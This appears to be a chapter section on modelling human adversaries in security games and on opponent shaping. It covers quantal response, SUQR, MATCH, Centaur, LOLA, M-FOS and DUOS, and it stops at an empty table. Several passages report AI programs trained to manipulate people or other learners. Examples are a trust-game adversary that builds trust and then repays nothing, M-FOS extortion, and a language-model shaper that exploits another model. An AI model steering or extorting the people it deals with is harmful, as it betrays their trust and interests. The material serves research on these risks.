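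Suppose one patrol boat protects a ferry terminal and a warehouse. An attacker gains 4 from a successful attack on either and loses 4 if the boat is there. The defender loses 10 if an attack on the terminal succeeds, 2 if an attack on the warehouse succeeds, and nothing if the boat is there.

Against a perfectly rational attacker, the defender should keep the boat at the terminal just over half the time. The attacker then chooses the warehouse, and the defender loses about 1 on average. But if the boat is at the terminal 51% of the time, an attacker who chooses the terminal by mistake gives up only 0.16 on average, while the defender's expected loss rises to 4.9.

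A plan based on quantal response uses the Boltzmann model to predict how often attackers will choose each target, then minimises the defender's average loss. Researchers have estimated β at 0.76 from experiments with volunteers. With that value, the boat should spend about 71% of its time at the terminal.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the attacker's average payoff with a "subjective utility". This version is called SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people in ten games:

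Subjective utility = -9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty, a negative number)

With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters attackers as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use a simple rule like this instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities. Some may also dislike being caught, which would be a preference rather than a mistake, but the defender can use the prediction in either case.

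*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) presents MATCH, a method that limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a set ratio of the attacker's own loss, without predicting which mistakes attackers will make. With a ratio of 1, a mistake that leaves the attacker 2 points worse off can leave the defender at most 2 points worse off than a rational attack would. A ratio of 0 gives the same worst-case protection as a maximin plan, and a very large ratio gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

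The table compares the plans for the port. The last column shows the defender's average loss if attackers follow the quantal response model with β = 0.76.

| Plan | Boat's time at terminal | Loss if attacker chooses warehouse | Loss if attacker chooses terminal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Just over 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| MATCH, ratio of 1 | 64% | 1.29 | 3.57 | 1.63 |
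| SUQR | 66% | 1.32 | 3.40 | 1.58 |
| Quantal response | 71% | 1.42 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| Maximin | 83% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The plan designed for a rational attacker is the best one if the attacker never makes mistakes, but by far the worst against typical volunteers. Against these volunteers, even the maximin plan, which uses no information about the attacker, loses little more than half as much.

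### Testing the plans on people

Researchers tested these plans with an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure". Three guards protect eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Players see the chance that each gate has a guard, and the reward and penalty for choosing it. For example, one gate had a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so choosing it was worth 1.51 points on average.

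In Yang and colleagues' experiments, quantal response plans earned the defender more than COBRA, the best earlier method. COBRA prepares for any attack whose value to the attacker is within a small limit of the best attack's value. Pita and colleagues object that COBRA offers no protection against mistakes even slightly larger than that limit.

Researchers compared MATCH with quantal response in 8,823 games played by 363 people, using 104 sets of payoffs. The players, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, received $1.50 plus 15 cents for each point they earned in a small sample of their games. Of the 100 sets of payoffs new to this study, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52.

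Quantal response did badly partly because it predicted people's choices poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions for 83 of the 100 sets. The researchers then fitted β separately for 15 sets and tried again with 41 people. MATCH was still significantly better in eight, and quantal response in none. But they had chosen all 15 from the sets in which MATCH had already won, so this second test was biased towards MATCH.

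SUQR reversed the overall result. Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 sets of payoffs. SUQR's predictions were compatible with people's choices in 51 of them, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. The researchers then compared patrol plans in experiments where 547 people played 11,102 games in total. The online players received $1 plus a bonus based on their results. Each row of the table covers 22 sets of payoffs, which the researchers selected so that the competing plans would differ.

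| Players and game | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

SUQR's advantage was largest when the people and the game resembled those in its training data. It shrank with different people or a larger game. In the larger game, it recovered after the researchers re-estimated its weights from 388 choices.

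The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their estimated β was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. This is a small difference. Given two targets whose average values differ by one point, someone with β = 0.91 would pick the worse one 29% of the time, compared with 32% for someone with β = 0.77. The SUQR plan beat the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets, and 19 of those wins were statistically significant.

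Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the subjective utility formula and used SUQR to choose MATCH's ratio. SUQR then did significantly better than MATCH in only five sets and significantly worse in three. Much of SUQR's original advantage therefore came from better information about what attracts attackers, which a robust plan can also use.

### When the fitted model is wrong

Suppose the defender of the port estimates β at 3 and plans accordingly, keeping the boat at the terminal about 59% of the time. If the estimate is right, the defender loses 1.22 on average, compared with 1.29 under MATCH. If the true β is 0.76, the defender loses 1.91, compared with 1.63 under MATCH. If β can only be 3 or 0.76, the fitted plan is better than MATCH only when the defender is at least 80% sure of the estimate.

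A defender who has some data but doesn't trust one exact estimate of β can plan for a range of values. *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games* does this for computer security by minimising the largest possible regret. If β could be anywhere from 0.76 to 3, the port's defender should keep the boat at the terminal about 65% of the time. The average loss is then at most 0.08 higher than with the best plan for the true β. MATCH does almost as well in this example, with a largest regret of 0.10, although it uses no estimate of β.

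The defender can also make the model more accurate where accuracy matters most. The usual approach fits a model that predicts attacks as accurately as possible, then calculates the best patrol. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) instead trains the model to maximise the defender's payoff from the resulting patrol. Errors in predicting how often people attack valuable targets therefore matter more in training than errors about worthless ones.

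On data from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this approach raised the defender's payoff by up to 33%, but the usual approach did better with eight targets and fewer than ten training games. The gain persisted with more data, possibly because people's choices also depended on things the model didn't include, such as where a target appeared on the screen.

### Ports and wildlife parks

The US Coast Guard schedules patrols with PROTECT, a system based on quantal response. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, its use began in Boston in April 2011 and spread to New York in early 2012, then to Los Angeles and Long Beach. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Coast Guard considers the Boston deployment a success.

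That is the judgement of the organisation using the system, and it doesn't show whether quantal response predicts terrorists' choices. Attacks on ports are so rare that even a port with a bad schedule would probably see none for many years. The experiments with volunteers are better evidence about the model, although a volunteer who loses 15 cents may behave very differently from a terrorist.

Wildlife rangers have more data because poachers strike often and leave snares behind. But the rangers don't know exactly what each place is worth to a poacher. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) handles this by replacing the reward and penalty in SUQR with a single number for each target, estimated from past attacks. This works because a target's other features stay fixed while the patrols change.

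In field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas that prediction software had marked high-risk than in areas it had marked low-risk. The software learned from patrol records and did not use the quantal response formula. These tests show that poaching is partly predictable, but finding more signs of it doesn't prove that the patrols reduced it. Butler and colleagues also warn that past attacks are an unreliable guide if a clever attacker has planted misleading ones.

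### General models of human choice

Quantal response and SUQR each need new parameters for a new kind of game. A general model might avoid this by learning from many kinds of experiment at once. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a written description of the experiment and the person's choices so far.

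Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing specialised models. It also made useful predictions when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure, and for some subject areas missing from its training data. If this holds more widely, a defender could predict attackers' choices in a new game without first running an experiment.

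Critics dispute what these results show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could learn almost any data with regular patterns, including data unrelated to human thought. It also points out that Centaur includes no proposed mechanism for how people decide. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) rejects the claim that such models apply across all areas of human behaviour.

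*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur's performance on a two-stage task. A person's first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, which may then earn a reward. Some people repeat any first choice that led to a reward. Others use a better strategy and consider whether the choice led to the reward by its usual route or by luck. In simulations, Centaur reproduced the human mixture of the two strategies, although it has no explicit mechanism for the better one.

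Reproducing that mixture is easier than predicting what one person will do next. Centaur's average score for predicting real people's choices in this task is equivalent to giving the choice they made a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. People's choices may be too random for any model to do much better.

A defender can use a model that predicts attacks accurately even if it doesn't explain how people think. But a new patrol plan changes the situation attackers face, and a model that has only learned patterns from old situations may fail. A model that correctly represents how attackers reason would be more likely to keep predicting well. Zhu and colleagues' approach is a promising compromise, since it keeps an explicit account of how people reason and uses a neural network only to adjust that account to each game.

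### Programs trained to steer people's choices

A learned model can also serve as a practice opponent for a program that manipulates people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such programs in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in an ordinary version of a task.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a chosen result. This took far more practice games than they could have run with people.
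3. They tested the adversary on new people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a one-cent reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one of the squares, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It assigned rewards to the target square when people were likely to choose it, and to the other square when they were unlikely to notice. The 157 people chose the target square 70% of the time.

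They saw more rewards from one square and chose it more often, which was sensible given what they knew, so their choices don't show that they were irrational. An adversary that controls what people learn can steer them without relying on any mistake in their reasoning.

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common ones but not for the rare ones, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary could only change the order, and it placed more rare shapes towards the end. The 139 people tested made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so these figures describe fairly attentive people.

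The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary, designed to earn as much as possible, made large repayments at first to gain people's trust, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a program that chose its repayments at random.

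Another version, tested on 155 people, tried to make both sides' total earnings equal. If a person invested 10 units, it paid back about 10 of the resulting 30, which left each side with 20. This version produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either the random program or the profit-seeking one. The same method can therefore work for or against the person, depending on the goal its designer chooses.

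The adversaries did somewhat worse against people than against the imitations. In the task with the squares, the imitation chose the preferred square 76% of the time, compared with 70% for people. One reason may be that the test subjects came from a different group. Another is that an adversary creates situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, so the imitation has little data on them to learn from. An adversary also needs the right model of its target. The adversary trained for people got a simple learning program to choose the preferred square only 55% of the time, while one trained for that program achieved 73%.

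## Influencing an agent that learns

Most of the methods described so far treat the other agent's habits as fixed. But many people and programs learn from experience, and what they learn depends partly on how others respond to them. A supplier will probably keep delivering late if it loses no orders as a result, but may improve if it loses a few. A customer can therefore place orders in a way that influences how the supplier will behave next month. Researchers call influencing another agent's learning in this way opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a partner.

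### Anticipating the other agent's next step

Many learning programs improve in small steps. A program's behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. At each step, the program works out the gradient, which is the direction of change that would raise its expected payoff fastest, and moves a little way in that direction. If V<sub>1</sub> is agent 1's expected payoff and δ is the size of the step, the update is:

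θ<sub>1</sub> ← θ<sub>1</sub> + δ∇<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>)

An agent that learns this way is a naive learner, because it treats the other agent's parameters as fixed even though that agent is learning too.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the other will take one naive step of size η, and tries to raise its own payoff after that step. This adds a second term to the update:

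θ<sub>1</sub> ← θ<sub>1</sub> + δ∇<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + δη(∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup>∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub>

The factor ∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>1</sub> measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's behaviour, and ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub> measures how much agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Nothing one player does can change this, so the added term is zero. When the players repeat the game, each can respond to what the other did in the previous round.

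Suppose Ruth cooperates with probability *r* after a round in which Sam cooperated, and never after he defected. Sam cooperates with probability *y* in every round. Their long-run average payoffs are:

Ruth: -2 + (2 - *r*)*y*

Sam: -2 + (2*r* - 1)*y*

Both start at one half. If Ruth is a naive learner, she sees only that raising *r* would reduce her payoff by 0.5 per unit, so she lowers *r*. Once *r* is below one half, Sam loses by cooperating and learns to defect. They end up with -2 each.

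LOLA's added term is (2 - *r*) × 2 × η, which is 3η at the start. If η is 0.5, the benefit of 1.5 outweighs the loss of 0.5, so Ruth raises *r*. Sam then gains by cooperating, and both end up cooperating nearly all the time. But if Sam learns slowly, with η at 0.1, the benefit is only 0.3 and Ruth lowers *r* as before. She looks only one step ahead, so she ignores everything Sam would learn later.

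### LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, each agent had five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The table shows averages at the end of 50 training runs.

| Pair of agents | Play consistent with tit for tat | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners, exact gradients | 20.8% | -1.98 |
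| LOLA agents, exact gradients | 81.0% | -1.06 |
| Naive learners, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | -1.98 |
| LOLA agents, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | -1.17 |

Naive learners therefore did about as badly as if they had always defected, while LOLA agents came close to -1, the payoff for full cooperation. When a LOLA agent played against a naive learner, it got -1.28 and the naive learner got -1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA agent gained more.

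The researchers also tried the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour. An agent dealing with a stranger would have to make the same kind of estimate, and would also have to guess the stranger's payoffs and learning rule.

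### When both agents try to shape each other

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes the method inconsistent whenever the other agent learns differently, including by LOLA.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the harm with a game in which two riders face opposite ways on a tandem. If they push with forces *x* and *y*, the first rider's loss is (*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup> - 2*x* and the second's is (*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup> - 2*y*. Each would like to pedal forwards, but they waste effort if both do. At equilibrium the forces add up to 1. If each rider pushes with a force of 0.5, both losses are 0.

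When both riders use LOLA, each pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off in response. With a step size of 0.1, their forces add up to 4/3 and their average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, multiplies LOLA's shaping term by a number *p* between 0 and 1. At *p* = 0 the agent still predicts the other's next step, but does not try to influence it. The method sets *p* afresh at each update, using the smaller of the values from two rules:

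1. If the shaping term pulls too strongly against the update without shaping, *p* falls until the two no longer conflict.
2. If both agents' gradients are close to zero, so that neither has much reason to move, *p* falls towards zero as well.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the method can settle only where both gradients are zero, and that it will settle at a stable point of this kind if it starts close enough. In 300 simulated runs on the tandem, it reached an average loss of 0. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it mostly learned tit for tat and did as well as LOLA, whereas agents that predicted without shaping mostly defected. The change makes the method more stable, but the agent still needs to know the other's parameters and payoffs, and still looks only one step ahead.

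Instability can lead to very low payoffs. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) ran LOLA in a version of Chicken where each driver loses 100 in a crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1. Against a naive learner, LOLA went straight and averaged 0.94. Two LOLA agents averaged -85.96 each, because both kept going straight to make the other swerve.

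### Turning the other's learning into a game

Lu and colleagues propose a method, M-FOS, that looks much further ahead. It treats the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is a choice of policy:

1. The two agents play the ordinary game with their current policies.
2. The other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule, which M-FOS doesn't need to know.
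3. M-FOS observes both policies and chooses its own policy for the next game.

After 100 updates, the training software adjusts M-FOS to increase its total payoff over the whole sequence. A move that loses payoff now can therefore be worthwhile if it improves what the other agent learns over many later updates.

The table shows average payoffs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Other agent | M-FOS | Other agent's payoff |
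|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | -0.51 | -2.14 |
| LOLA | -0.73 | -2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | -1.01 | -1.01 |

The naive learner got less than the -2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep the learner cooperating. The learner changed its policy too slowly to protect itself.

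M-FOS's result against LOLA is less secure than it looks, because it depended on the training method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS by two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. Only the version trained by a genetic algorithm, which keeps random changes that work, beat LOLA. The other version scored -1.03 against LOLA's -1.02. The score of -0.51 against the naive learner came from that other version, while the genetic algorithm version scored -0.745.

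### How shaping becomes extortion

M-FOS also played against an agent that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and chose the best response to it, but M-FOS still averaged -0.71. Its policy was close to one of the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, which tie the two players' payoffs together in a fixed ratio.

Ruth can do the same by setting *r* at 0.6. If Sam always defects, both get -2. If he always cooperates, he gets -1.8 and Ruth gets -0.6. Sam does best by cooperating, but whatever he does, Ruth gains seven points over mutual defection for every point he gains. The better Sam is at pursuing his own payoff, the more reliably this works. He could refuse in the hope of a better offer, but a naive learner never considers that Ruth might change her policy in response.

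Whether M-FOS extorts or cooperates depends largely on its training partner. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS agents trained against naive learners often exploit them, while two M-FOS agents trained together learn to reciprocate. To get reciprocation, Lu and colleagues started each agent against naive learners and gradually replaced them with the other M-FOS agent.

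### What a strategist can secure

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves what is possible against a whole class of learners, whereas the experiments tested particular programs against one another. A no-regret learner's average regret per round, compared with the best single action, shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

A strategist who faces such a learner can earn, on average, almost as much as a Stackelberg leader, who announces a strategy in advance. The strategist plays the leader's best strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response the strategist wants is strictly the learner's best. The learner can choose other actions in only a shrinking share of rounds, because otherwise its regret would grow. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that others always match or beat. In Chicken, a driver who always goes straight will teach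 a no-regret learner to swerve and earn close to 1 a round.

The strategist can't do better than the Stackelberg payoff if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret. Swap regret is how much more a player could have earned by picking a replacement for each of its actions and playing that replacement every time it had played the original action.

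Otherwise the strategist can sometimes earn more, particularly against "mean-based" learners, which nearly always choose the action with the best record so far. Several widely used algorithms are mean-based. The following game shows how a strategist can exploit them. The strategist chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | -1, -1 | -2, 0 |
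| Down | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A Stackelberg leader can get no more than 0 here. But suppose the strategist plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. In the first half, the learner chooses Left, which accumulates 50 points. Middle's total would be -500 and Right's 0. In the second half, Left's total drops below Right's after about 50 rounds, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 point a round, but its total doesn't get back to 0 until the end of the game. The strategist gets 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

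The learner ends with a total of 0 and has no regret, because playing any single action in every round would not have earned it more. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned more in every round when it played Right. Low regret, which the earlier advertising study used as its standard of good learning, therefore doesn't protect a learner from being steered by another player.

Deng and colleagues show that the best plan against a mean-based learner depends on the running totals of its actions, but they leave open how to compute that plan efficiently. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how a strategist can learn to reach the Stackelberg outcome through repeated play against a no-regret learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examines how hard the strategist's problem is.

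### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape how another learns. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, and played games of 20 rounds, choosing each action by producing a single letter. The ordinary learner updated after every game, and the only history in its prompt was the last round's result. The shaper updated after five games, and its prompt also included a count of how often each result had occurred in those games, so it could learn from how the other agent changed.

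The table shows average payoffs per round after training. The Prisoner's Dilemma in these tests pays each player 1 for mutual defection.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | -0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

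In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut back its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. The learner kept cooperating, although always defecting would have earned it at least 1 per round. It aimed for a higher payoff with each update, yet ended up behaving irrationally. Learners that started out more cooperative ended up slightly worse off.

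In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the payoffs always add up to zero. A no-regret learner can't lose 0.99 a round for long. Training this model with the usual reward-based method for language models evidently didn't prevent such losses.

The Stag Hunt result is the most encouraging for cooperation. About 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on the worse equilibrium, but every pair with a shaper reached the better one. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, since mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues also got mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. This shows that a shaper with such payoffs can teach an ordinary learner to cooperate, but not that a selfish one would.

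All of this involved one small model and games with two actions. The agents also couldn't talk to each other, whereas most deployed language models can.

### Shaping from experience alone

In simple games, M-FOS needs access to the other agent's policy. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method meant to let an agent learn only from what it observes in play. DUOS uses a neural network as the learning rule. After each match, the network takes as input how often each situation arose, what both players did and what the agent earned. It then outputs changes to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation.

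The researchers trained the network over sequences of 100 matches. It faced a copy of itself 40% of the time and a naive learner 40%, and the rest of its opponents almost always cooperated or almost always defected. When it played a copy, each agent's reward was the average of their two payoffs. The researchers then trained opponents to beat DUOS and added them to the training opponents. This cut DUOS's exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.

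In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner each began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of them and DUOS in 16.4%. To check that DUOS had shaped the learner, the researchers paired new naive learners with DUOS's final policy, fixed from the start. Those learners cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so the sequence of changes in DUOS's policy had made the first learner cooperate. When DUOS played a copy of itself, cooperation reached 99.8%.

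Lee and colleagues also held a tournament in five games. In each game, they scored every method from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, then averaged the scores across games. DUOS came first with 0.815, ahead of SHAPER (0.713), M-FOS (0.614) and the naive learner (0.391). SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), is a simplified M-FOS designed for larger games. DUOS won only the Prisoner's Dilemma outright. It earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings there, but still won because scores were based on payoffs, not on beating each opponent. In Chicken, neither DUOS nor the other two shapers would swerve, so they mostly crashed.

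Results in larger games are mixed. In the Coin Game, SHAPER and M-FOS took the top two places, while DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary learning and did no shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes another method, Advantage Alignment, as suitable for many agents who each see only part of the situation. But Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment and a related method, *LOQA* (2024), out of their tournament because they could not reproduce the published results. Their versions of the methods may be at fault, but claims that shaping scales need independent confirmation.

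### Agents that don't follow their payoffs

LOLA's added term is useful only if the other agent responds to its payoffs. Suppose Sam decides each move by tossing a coin, whatever Ruth does. Her average payoff is then -1 - *r*/2, so she should never cooperate. But LOLA assumes that Sam is learning, so if Ruth follows it with η at 0.5, she will raise *r* to 1 and lose half a point a round compared with never cooperating.

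Sam may also be learning to finish ahead of Ruth rather than to score points. In that case he cares about his payoff minus hers, which is (3*r* - 3)*y*. This falls as he cooperates more, unless Ruth always rewards cooperation, in which case it stays the same. So no setting of *r* will teach him to cooperate, and a shaper that assumes he wants points will keep adjusting its offer without success.

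Methods that learn from another agent's actual reactions, such as M-FOS and DUOS, can in principle discover that the agent doesn't respond. DUOS was trained against opponents with fixed habits, though none of those opponents entered the tournament. But these methods first need many examples of the other agent learning. M-FOS was trained on thousands of simulated games at once, which is impossible with one customer or one supplier. Training against a simulated customer or supplier works only as well as the simulation matches how the real one learns. In the closest evidence from people, Dezfouli and colleagues trained programs against simulated human players, and the programs then did somewhat worse against real ones.

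It is therefore worth checking whether an agent responds at all before trying to shape it. Ruth could reward Sam's cooperation generously for 100 rounds and rarely for another 100. If he cooperates 70% of the time in one stretch and 50% in the other, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If there is no difference, he may be learning too slowly for her to notice, and she does better to treat his habits as fixed and choose a best response or a restricted response to them.

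If the result is positive, Ruth knows that she can influence Sam, but she still has to decide what to use that influence for. A shaper trained to maximise its own payoff will extort a partner who gives in, so anyone who wants cooperation has to build it into the shaper's goal, as Garcia Segura and colleagues did. Extortion can also drive a partner away, a risk that the simulations with naive learners leave out. People often refuse a bad deal even when accepting would earn them more, and the shaper can't teach a partner who has left.

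## Cooperating with an irrational partner

A partner's mistake can hurt both players, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game an opponent's mistake never hurts a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games played by a program and a person. In the zero-sum game, the program chooses the branch where it is sure of at least 3, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the other game, both players receive the same payoff, and the program chooses the branch that leads to 8 if the person plays well. When the person makes a mistake, each gets 1, the worst result in the game.

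### What changes outside zero-sum games

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same average payoff, and the players still get that payoff if they follow different equilibria. Neither is true of mixed-motive games. The Stag Hunt has one equilibrium that gives each player 3 and another that gives each player 1. A player who aims for the first while the other player aims for the second gets 0.

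Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, describe a game with two equilibria, where the players' payoffs are 4 and 2 in one and 3 and 5 in the other. If each player picks an equilibrium at random, they fail to match half the time and both get 0. Each then averages 1.75, less than the 2 that a maximin strategy would have guaranteed.

Maximin players miss the joint gain in the Stag Hunt, but they don't always do worse. In another of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games, each player picks a single action. Both players face the same payoffs, so the table shows only one player's payoff for each combination of actions.

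| | Other player picks x | Other player picks y | Other player picks z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player picks x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Player picks y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Player picks z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to play y, which gives them 5 each. The maximin action is z, because it guarantees 4, while y guarantees 3 and x only 1. Two maximin players both play z and get 6 each. The best response to z is x, which gives the responder 7 but the maximin player 8.

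Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when each player has only two actions, two maximin players can't both do better than in every equilibrium. If one of them has a third action, both can, and this still holds after small changes in the payoffs. Equilibrium can also pay both players more than mutual maximin, and that result is just as robust. In another of their three-action games, the equilibrium pays each player 29 and mutual maximin pays each 28.

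The ranking varies because maximin, unlike best responses, depends on how much the other player's action affects a player regardless of what that player does. If each player in the Stag Hunt also receives 3 whenever the other defects, no one's best response changes. But cooperating now guarantees 3 and defecting only 2, so maximin players cooperate and get 3 each. They still miss the better equilibrium, which is now mutual defection and gives each player 4.

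These comparisons mostly concern pairs in which both players follow the same rule. They help in judging whether a habit could survive in a population, but a player can't choose a partner's rule and still needs to estimate what that particular partner will do.

An agent that exploits its estimate of what a partner will do can end up worse off. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players usually get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Sam has cooperated with Ruth for 50 rounds. A model that only counts his past actions predicts that he will cooperate again, and Ruth's best response to that prediction is to defect.

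If Sam cooperates whatever happens, Ruth will earn 250 over the next 50 rounds by always defecting. If he was cooperating only because she did, she will earn 5 once and then 1 a round, for a total of 54, when continued cooperation would have earned her 150. His record fits both explanations because Ruth has never defected.

### Forgiving mistakes

Tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, became famous by winning computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. But two players who both use it can't recover from a mistake.

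Suppose Sam defects once by accident. Ruth copies his defection in the next round, while he copies her earlier cooperation. He then copies her defection, and they keep taking turns defecting, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. If each move has a 1% chance of being wrong, the next mistake comes after about 50 rounds, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each player averages 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

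Generous tit for tat cooperates after a defection with some probability *g*. A higher *g* ends retaliation sooner, but if *g* is too high, the other player can profit by defecting on purpose. The limit follows from what a single deliberate defection would earn:

1. The defector gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
2. In the next round, the defector goes back to cooperating. The generous player cooperates with probability *g*, so the defector averages 3*g* instead of 3, a loss of 3(1 - *g*).
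3. The generous player has now seen cooperation again, so both cooperate from then on.

Defecting once is therefore profitable if 2 is greater than 3(1 - *g*), that is, if *g* is above one third. Someone who defected in every round would average 5*g* + (1 - *g*), or 1 + 4*g*, which is more than 3 only if *g* is above one half. One third is the lower limit, so a player who wants to forgive as often as possible without rewarding defection should forgive about one defection in three.

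The calculation counts the next round as much as the present one. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the limit falls to about 26%.

With *g* at one third, one mistake leads to an average of two retaliatory defections before cooperation resumes. The table compares this strategy with four others. The first column of payoffs is for games in which each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, and the second is for games without mistakes.

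| Strategy | Long-run payoff with a partner using the same strategy | Long-run payoff against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
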